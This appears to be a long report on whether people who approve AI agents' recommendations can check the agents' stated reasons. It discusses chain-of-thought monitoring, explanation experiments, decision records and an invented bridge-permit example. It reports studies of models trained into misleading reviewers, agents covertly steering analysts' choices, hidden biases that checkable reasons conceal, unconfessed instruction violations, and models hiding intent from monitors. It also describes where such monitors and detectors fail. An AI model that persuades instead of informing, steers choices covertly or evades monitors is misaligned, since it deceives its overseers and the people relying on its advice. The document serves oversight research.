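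METR gave models maths problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have both hidden its working and failed to mention the clue. METR also used another AI model as a detector, giving it the reasoning but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

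These results are good evidence that elaborate schemes are hard to keep out of a chain of thought, at least for the models METR tested. They are less reassuring about simple preferences, because an agent can favour applicants from one part of town without working anything out on a scratchpad. The detector also caught nearly all uses of easy clues, but probably because a correct answer to an impossibly hard problem looks suspicious without a solution. A recommendation to hire one of two good candidates doesn't look suspicious, because there are good reasons to hire either.

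Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 recommendations depend on something improper. A detector as accurate as METR's would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag about 376 sound ones. Someone would have to examine all 475, and roughly four in five would be false alarms. METR's conclusion would apply to signatories only if the designer also gave them, or a monitor working for them, the agent's chain of thought.

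### Faithful reasons and detectable faults

A signatory wants to know whether the stated reasons drove the agent's decision and whether she would notice if those reasons were bad. Li and colleagues report two case studies in which evidence on one question didn't answer the other.

In the first, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B examined computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the answer. The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it gave the right grade only 42%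 of the time. It would have scored 53% by grading every analysis correct.

One analysis contained a false claim that a program would reserve too little memory for a piece of text and overflow it. The argument was that the function measuring the text would stop early at a null character, which marks the end of a text, while the functions copying the text would continue past it. The copying functions stop at the same character, so there was no overflow of that kind, but the jury unanimously accepted the argument. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but not hopeless. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better judges, but that would not make the reasoning more faithful.

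In the second study, the researchers told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. For example, the model correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimage, then switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" preferred that answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But it could have done so without reading the reasoning, because every changed answer was the hinted one and every unchanged answer was correct. In the cases selected for closer study, about 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but seven attempts to trace its influence to a specific part of the model failed. It is therefore unclear whether the mentions described how the hint had worked.

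Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should state which links between the computation, the reasoning, the answer and the reader they have tested. A university could conclude from the second study that the monitor is fit to flag similar cases of undue deference in an AI tutor, but it couldn't present the tutor's reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answers. Under this proposal, a hospital also couldn't cite a model's faithfulness score as evidence that its doctors will catch the model's mistakes. It would have to test the doctors on answers that contain mistakes.

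### When a signatory can adopt an unfaithful reason

Some reasons are good enough to adopt however the agent arrived at its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a school arithmetic problem in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y for the number of bananas in a basket, then continued with the correct y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the mistake. They count this silent correction as unfaithful, but anyone can check that twice 70 is 140. Similarly, a mathematician who has followed every step of a proof can adopt it even if the model got the idea from a leaked answer key. If a proof is valid, no equally valid proof from the same premises can reach the opposite conclusion, so how the model found the proof doesn't affect whether the conclusion is true.

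A reader can check a calculation on its own only if the page includes everything needed to interpret it. The bridge engineer can check the capacity for a truck crossing alone, but she has to judge separately whether anyone will close the other lane. If she knew that the agent's first calculation had failed, she would see how much depends on that closure.

Statistical results depend even more on what the analyst tried first. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent comparisons between two treatments that don't differ at all, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only a comparison that came out positive, a doctor can repeat the arithmetic, find no errors and still adopt a false result.

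Discretionary choices are harder, because there are usually true and relevant reasons for more than one option. Suppose 40 small businesses apply to a council for grants, and it has money for 10. An agent ranks them and gives reasons, and an officer signs the list. Unknown to her, the agent favours businesses in the richer half of town. A bakery there has traded for twelve years, but its sales are growing by only 3% a year. A repair shop in the poorer half has traded for four years, and its sales are growing by 20%. The agent puts the bakery first and writes that its long record shows resilience.

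The officer checks the accounts and finds that the statement is true. But if each business had been at the other's address, the agent would have put the repair shop first and written that its rapid growth promised new jobs. That statement would also have been true, and the officer would have signed it just as readily. Checking whether the stated reasons are true can't reveal the bias, because the bias determined which reasons the agent stated. The models that switched between definitions of a city's area did much the same thing.

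She could defend the bakery's grant quite well if asked about it, but she would struggle to tell the owner of the repair shop why growth had counted for other applicants and not for him. She has adopted reasons for funding the bakery, but she signed a ranking of forty businesses. Herbert would have the same problem with April's application if all his system gave him were true reasons for preferring someone else.

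Even a conclusive reason can be part of a biased ranking. If the rules exclude any business without a tax certificate, the officer can adopt a missing certificate as the reason for rejecting an applicant. But the agent may have checked for missing certificates only in applications from the poorer half of town, which would make the list as a whole unfair even though each rejection was correct.

The council could look for the bias by swapping addresses between otherwise unchanged applications and running the ranking again. If it did this for 300 pairs and the order never changed, it could be about 95% confident that the order would change in fewer than 1% of similar pairs. If the order changed in 30 pairs, the officer shouldn't adopt the agent's reasons for the ranking, even if they were accurate. Finding no changes would not rule out a preference for something the council hadn't thought to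 vary, such as fluent English.

A council can check an agent's stated reasons by having it judge an application afresh with a different address, which it can't do with a colleague who remembers the original. It also has more reason to check an agent, since one agent's preference may affect every application the council receives. It is still fair to object to demanding perfect faithfulness from an agent, because human colleagues also give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds, and councils sign off their recommendations all the time.

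If the agent fails the test, the officer can still use it to collect the trading records, growth figures and certificates for all forty businesses. She would then decide how much each factor should count and rank the businesses herself. The agent's preference for one half of town would no longer determine the reasons, but she would need to check that it had collected the facts equally carefully for both halves.

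## Structuring a justification so that it can be checked

Even a faithful justification may not help a signatory decide whether a particular recommendation is right. In most of the many experiments in which people received AI advice with explanations, the explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad. In the exceptions, the explanations usually made the advice easier to check.

### Explanations that make people agree

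In early experiments, people often did better when an AI system explained its advice. But the AI was usually much more accurate than they were, so they would have improved just by agreeing with it more. To rule this out, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The study recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

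On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The book reviews didn't show this pattern, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided. The problem wasn't just poor explanations, since highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than the AI's own.

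*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with text from current chatbots. In the study, 308 people saw difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
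| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers in every condition because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. They did so least often when an answer came with links alone, and adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. The links were real and mostly accurate, which an agent's might not be. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also notes that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer.

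Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. An agent that deletes contradictions from its justification without resolving them therefore removes a useful warning.

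### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. They ran five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was wrong one time in five. Some people also saw the AI's path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

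In small and medium mazes, showing the path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, it reduced the share of wrong exits that people accepted, because following a line is much less work than solving a big maze. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did no better than giving the exit alone. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also led them to accept fewer wrong exits.

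Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

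Explanations can also help without proving anything. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they guessed someone's income bracket or profession. On the income task, people were right 61.1% of the time alone and 60.6% when they saw how much weight the AI gave each detail. They were right 71.1% of the time when they saw the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's guess and the truth for each. The corresponding figures for the profession task were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. Participants became suspicious if the AI had been wrong about both similar people. The study was small and exploratory, but a permit agent could similarly show its results for two similar bridges beside an engineer's full analyses.

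Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. This is true for a maze, but not for the parts of a bridge analysis that the engineer leaves to the agent.

Newer experiments broadly support the idea that checking matters, though their samples are small. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to hard engineering entrance questions. Half the answers were wrong. Explanations that argued for the AI's answer raised the share of answers the graduates judged correct from 57.3% to 66.0%. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is too harsh, because acceptance rose from 60.9% to 75.0% for right answers and only from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones.

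People did better when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, accepting 67.7% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones. Only 25 people read each version, though, so differences of a few points could be chance. Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining both of the AI's leading answers, but overall accuracy did not improve.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people answer LSAT questions. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 55.5% for those who saw the expert explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues. Those expert explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers little to check. On visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their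 accuracy. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, yet people left more than half of the AI's errors on these questions uncorrected.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers about a document. Both extracted passages and AI explanations made checking more efficient, but people who saw the explanations relied on the AI more and missed errors. When an answer combined several parts of the document, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the document alone. A bridge recommendation also combines several parts of an inspection report, so its justification should direct the engineer to the report rather than paraphrase it.

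Before deployment, a designer can test whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of this called error verifiability.

### A record with five parts

Lumbroso proposes that an agent record every consequential choice in five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the agent's confidence and the grounds for it, and a falsifier. The falsifier is a condition that would have changed the recommendation. In Lumbroso's example, a team is deciding how to keep users logged in to a mobile app. The record recommends digital passes that renew themselves over a central server that checks every request, because the passes suit mobile apps. The falsifier is a requirement from security reviewers that the team be able to cut off a user at the very next request, which would make the server the better choice.

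A falsifier should state a condition that would change the choice, but it is easy to write one that states only the consequence of being wrong. All ten that Lumbroso audited from his own projects did this, giving consequences such as a week of extra work. An engineer who reads "If this is wrong, the bridge will need $2 million of repairs" learns how much is at stake but not what to check. She could act on "If corrosion has cut the girder's strength by more than 9%, refuse the crossing" by looking up how much strength the girder has lost.

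A companion rule requires every report on finished work to name what the agent did not verify. The reader still has to check that list, since the agent can leave things out of it too.

Lumbroso grades reasons by how much checking they allow. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it includes what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. "The steel is sound" is legible, and adding the 9% limit makes it contestable. It becomes verifiable when someone can give the agent a report of worse corrosion and see whether it refuses. Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean checking whether the answer is correct. An engineer needs both kinds, since an agent can follow its stated reason consistently and still have the wrong limit.

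The grade also depends on the reader. AI agents built a mobile app for Lumbroso in a programming language he didn't know. He could test whether the app did what he wanted, but he could only read and question the agents' reasons for their technical choices.

The paper illustrates the method with three episodes: that app, a navigation strip for lecture slides, and the initial version of a software project. Lumbroso reports on his own work, made no comparison with other ways of working, and accepts that a skilled person with a capable model might have done as well without the method. In a fourth case, which is open to public inspection, a draft record for a software tool recommended turning an option off by default, and a reviewer who checked the code found that it had been off since 2022. The record keeps both the mistake and the correction. The stated premise gave the reviewer something to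 check, but the case can't show that the format led to the check.

Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia to show what happens without recorded reasons. Judges there could follow or ignore a recommendation based on a risk score without explaining why. The study found that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same score, the kind of racial disparity that Green describes. The pattern emerged only from later statistical analysis, and nobody knows whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap.

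### The reconstruction test

An agent that has learned to win approval can fill in all five parts convincingly. Lumbroso therefore proposes a reconstruction test. A second reader, who took no part in the work, receives only the record and a change to the facts, and predicts whether that change would alter the agent's choice. Someone then runs the same version of the model twice from the original instructions, once with the change and once without it. Neither run includes the record. If the prediction was right, the record has passed a check that the agent could not have prepared for.

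The transport department could try these changes on the bridge agent:

| Change to the case | Prediction from the record | What a wrong prediction might mean |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection report describes heavy corrosion | The agent refuses the crossing | The agent was not relying on the inspection |
| The three-year-old permit is missing from the files | The agent still recommends the crossing | The agent was relying on the old permit without disclosing it |
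| The haulage company has a different name | The agent still recommends the crossing | The name mattered, or the agent's answers vary from run to run |

When a prediction is wrong, the fresh run may have lacked some context, so the mismatch needs investigating before anyone concludes that the record is faulty. A correct prediction shows only that the record matches the agent's behaviour. The test is too slow to run on every permit, and Lumbroso intends it for periodic samples. He has not yet run it, even on his own example, so nobody knows how often records would pass.

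### Assurance cases and the Nimrod

Safety engineers already use a structured justification called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. It breaks a claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly, into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test result. Some versions also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument, along with the answer to each. A decision record is narrower because it concerns one choice between options. A falsifier changes that choice, while a defeater may only leave a claim without support. For example, if the inspection report turned out to describe the wrong bridge, the engineer could no longer sign, even though the mistake would not show that the truck is too heavy.

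A case can have all the right parts and still be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before the crash. It covered the compartment where the fire started but treated a fire there as improbable.

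Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the review, BAE Systems presented the work as complete without telling the ministry at the handover meeting that about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports. Many of those involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over thirty years was safe. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that focus on the main risks, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

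An agent could produce a safety case like the Nimrod's in minutes, with every section filled in. A designer can make such a case less dangerous by putting the open items next to the recommendation, so that a signatory can't approve it without seeing them. This format alone wouldn't have saved the Nimrod, because someone still had to doubt the word "improbable" and look up how often the aircraft had leaked fuel.

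### A record for the bridge permit

The record below is for the transformer truck and the 20-metre span, with invented figures. The governing member is the part of the bridge with the least strength to spare, in this case the third of six girders. The agent rates it by dividing the bending strength left after the bridge carries its own weight by the bending the truck causes, with safety margins of 1.25 and 1.1 standing in for those in a real rating code:

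rating = (3,900 − 1.25 × 900) / (1.1 × 2,200) = 2,775 / 2,420 = 1.15

The bending figures are in kilonewton-metres (kNm), and a rating below 1 means refusal.

| Line | Entry | Source | How the engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Let the truck cross alone, at up to 8 km/h, with the other lane closed | The lines below | Her own judgment, after the other lines |
| Load | 2,000 kN over the middle 15 m, bending the full width by 6,250 kNm | Haulier's application and bridge plans | Minutes for the sum, but the weight needs a weighbridge ticket |
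| Truck's effect on girder 3 | 32% of 6,250 is 2,000 kNm, plus 10% for bouncing at low speed, making 2,200 | Structural model | Minutes for the sum, longer for the 32% |
| Bridge's own weight on girder 3 | 18 kN per metre, or 900 kNm | Bridge plans | Minutes for the sum, but a site visit for any later resurfacing |
| Capacity of girder 3 | 3,900 kNm, with no measurable loss of steel | Plans, and inspection 14 months ago | Minutes to open both, but a site visit for the steel's condition today |
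| Result | Rating 1.15 for bending. The next lowest is 1.31, at the girder's end | Calculation and structural model | Minutes for the 1.15 |
| Rejected options | Other lane open, 0.97. Normal speed, 0.95. Detour, 58 km longer with two unrated bridges | Structural model and route map | Minutes to see that both ratings are below 1 |
| Confidence | High for the arithmetic, moderate overall because of the 32% and the lane closure | Agent's assessment | Compare with the lines above |
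| Falsifiers | Refuse if the other lane stays open, if girder 3 has lost over 9% of its capacity, or if the load exceeds 2,290 kN | Calculation | Minutes for the two limits |
| Not verified | Lane closure, actual truck weight, changes since the inspection, strength of the foundations | Gaps in the file | Outside evidence for each |
| Read but not used | Permit for a similar truck, three years old | Department files | Run the agent again without it |

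The engineer can check the sums in about 15 minutes. To check the 9% figure, she adds the truck's 2,420 to the 1,125 for the bridge's own weight and gets 3,545, which is 9% below 3,900. She can also see from the rejected options that the crossing is safe only at low speed and with the other lane closed, conditions that the one-line justification "Calculated capacity exceeds the load" would have left out.

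The 32% takes longer to check because it comes from the structural model and depends on where the truck drives. She doesn't need to reproduce it exactly, because the rating stays above 1 until the girder's share reaches about 37%. She can use a simpler method and see whether the answer falls safely below that. If she gets 36%, she should ask a specialist.

More work on the record won't settle the lines that need outside evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues make this point about citations. Early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist. Such a reference can look exactly like a real one, so nobody can tell them apart without searching the literature. A second AI system that reads the same text has the same problem. Likewise, the bridge record would be identical whether or not anyone was going to close the other lane.

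The department can decide in advance what evidence it will accept. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, suggest setting rules before an agent starts work about which sources it may use and how recent they must be. In their example, an agent that rebooks flights may use only airline availability less than 15 minutes old. The proposal is conceptual and they haven't tested it, but similar rules for permits would be easy to write. The department could require a weighbridge ticket and a recent inspection, and bar the agent from treating an old permit as evidence of strength. If nobody had confirmed the lane closure, the agent would leave that field visibly empty.

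The figures also allow a more precise reconstruction test. If the inspection report showed a 15% loss of capacity, the rating would fall to 0.90, so a second reader would predict a refusal.

Before signing, the engineer can deal with two of the unverified items by making the permit conditional on the haulier producing a weighbridge ticket and the police closing the other lane. No condition on the truck's journey can replace the missing analysis of the foundations, so she has to find an existing rating for them, do the analysis herself or send the truck another way.

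## Training an agent to inform the signatory rather than win approval

What an agent learns to write in records like the one for the bridge permit depends on what its developer rewards. Many developers ask people to rate a model's outputs, build a program to predict those ratings, and adjust the model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the ratings only reflect whether a reviewer approves, training can favour a persuasive account over a true one.

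### Approval as a training signal

A reviewer's approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose that half of an agent's answers are correct, and that the reviewer approves 80% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 62.5%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the reviewer approves 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 72.5% although no answer has improved. To gain as much by being right more often, the agent would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 79%, which on a hard task may be more difficult than learning to be convincing.

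Training that rewards only approval can't distinguish an agent that has become better at informing the signatory from one that has become better at winning approval, so it can produce the second without anyone intending it. It can also teach the agent to omit relevant facts. If engineers approve 95% of permit pages that leave out the unconfirmed lane closure and 70% of pages that mention it, the agent earns more reward on average by leaving it out.

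*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. The models answered two-choice questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Reviewers judged 250 outputs from each model, before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

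| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, with a reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

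Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the second row, the reviewers made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

Before training, the model often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that helped readers spot a bad explanation. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied on running tests, and the faulty programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

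When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had caught deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

The models were small even for 2024, and the reviewers had only minutes. For programs, the reward imitated how reviewers check code instead of using their actual approvals. An engineer with four hours to review a permit should do better, and we can't apply these error rates to current agents. But the incentive to win approval doesn't depend on model size, and a more capable model has more ways to be convincing.

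Later work suggests that people's ratings are a poor measure of how good advice is. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between about 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. A developer who used that answer as a reward would give the harmful advisers most of the reward a good adviser could get.

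Pleasing people doesn't always distort their decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked on 30 kinds of decision problem, some of them after chatting with an AI. The model framed its advice to suit each person's existing inclination, but the conversations significantly widened the gap between people with opposite inclinations in only one problem, and narrowed it in ten. An agent that agrees with its signatory may therefore be less dangerous than one that gives its own recommendation first.

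### The trial in which a coin chose the agent's side

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that a person's formal authorisation may not amount to a human decision. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

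Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the estimation of what effect something has had, worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They had data on an advice service for the member farms of a fictional cooperative, and had to recommend extending the service to every farm or ending it. On the way they had four choices to make, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

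- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' levels of output or their changes over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or in proportion to its production

Each decision had two options that competent analysts could defend. For each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

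Every analyst's agent had a side, so the comparison was between analysts whose agents had opposite ones. On the four analytical choices, an option was 72 percentage points more popular among analysts whose agent favoured it than among those whose agent opposed it. Someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time, which explains how the two figures fit together:

86% = 72% + ½ × 28%

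If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed.

Already having an opinion only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other side, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

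The agent's side on the final recommendation made a difference of only 17 points, which could be chance. But the four earlier coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, an agent can determine a recommendation through the choice of measure and method before anyone discusses the recommendation itself.

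Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Some may have judged the arguments and adopted them. But the analysts had the same problem as the grants officer with her ranking, because most of them would have defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

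KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, sets out the trial's limits. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and they used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Neither option was wrong, so an analyst with no view on how to weight farms could reasonably take a suggestion, and the 86% isn't an error rate. Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of rubber-stamping, but it can't support that claim because it doesn't separate people who were persuaded from people who went along.

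The instruction to take a side is fairly realistic, because an agent can favor particular options without it. KIberblick reports that an agent without that instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside a trial, everyone who used that agent would get nearly the same advice, and there would be no random assignment to show how many of their choices came from it.

Taking the agent away would also have drawbacks. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. AI helped the analysts avoid clear errors but made them less independent in choices that have no right answer.

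Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". Rewarding approval would not discourage that, because the one-sided case already succeeded most of the time. A developer could instead reward an agent for presenting the rejected option well enough that a competent person might choose it. Turner wants much the same information before he signs an analysis, including how the conclusion might change under the alternatives.

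### Rewarding work that a weaker checker can verify

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make correct work easier to check in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used school maths problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimated whether each was right. Training went in rounds:

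1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
4. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the next round began.

The sneaky prover is there to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the helpful prover could learn the same tricks that Wen and colleagues found, and nobody would notice.

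As training went on, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the reward didn't include human approval. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as in judging those of less heavily trained models. This is consistent with the result Wen and colleagues got by rewarding correctness, because such a reward removes the incentive to persuade without giving the model a reason to be readable.

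The helpful prover was easier to check but gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correct answers alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover also became better at fooling people, so a developer who uses this method must keep that model away from signatories.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to find the right answer, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the first model's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. This is attractive for arithmetic but could be harmful for ranking grant applications, because the translator could supply checkable reasons for an order that the first model had reached on other grounds.

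Both methods need problems with known answers, which a council doesn't have for its grants. A transport department has them for the bridges its engineers have already analysed in full, and could use those bridges to train a permit agent to write calculations that a simple checking program can confirm or refute.

### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

An agent could also do the job in one text and report what went wrong in another, as in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). After its main answer, the model is asked for a "confession", a full account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. Another model grades the confession only for honesty. The grade does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for reporting a shortcut.

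The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to make it invent facts, break instructions, scheme or game tests. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If an agent broke its instructions in 20% of runs, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. The model often confessed even before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

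The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to get a good grade. This is plausible for a flagrant violation, such as deleting a test instead of passing it, because a cover story takes more work than an admission. It is less plausible for a subtle violation, where the grader may not know the truth and the confession again has to satisfy a fallible judge. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has no information about, so an agent that misread the bridge plans would sincerely report that it had followed them.

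For a signatory, the confession would usefully supplement the list of unverified items in the agent's record. The bridge agent might state in its confession that it was supposed to confirm the lane closure and didn't. A department could easily undermine this by using confessions to pick out bad runs and training the agent to avoid such runs. Honesty would then reduce the agent's reward again, and the agent might learn to confess less instead of checking more.

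### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A faithful explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to a slightly different case, and a developer can train a model by rewarding explanations that do this. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this approach. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought for one question and predicts the first model's answer to an altered version of the question. The chain of thought earns reward if the prediction is right.

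In tests with planted cues, this training raised a monitor's accuracy in spotting a cue's influence by about 35 percentage points. With more general changes to the questions, prediction improved by only about 2 points. The method therefore works well mainly on influences that developers think to plant, a limit it shares with the hint tests.

This reward acts on the chain of thought, so a developer who wants to help signatories would have to apply it to the justification that signatories read. The reward could also change the agent's decisions, since a model becomes easier to predict if it follows simpler rules. Simpler rules may suit a permit office, but a hospital would want to check that its agent hadn't started ignoring unusual patients.

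Penalising unwanted content in the chain of thought is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that it can push a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

### What current agents leave out of their reports

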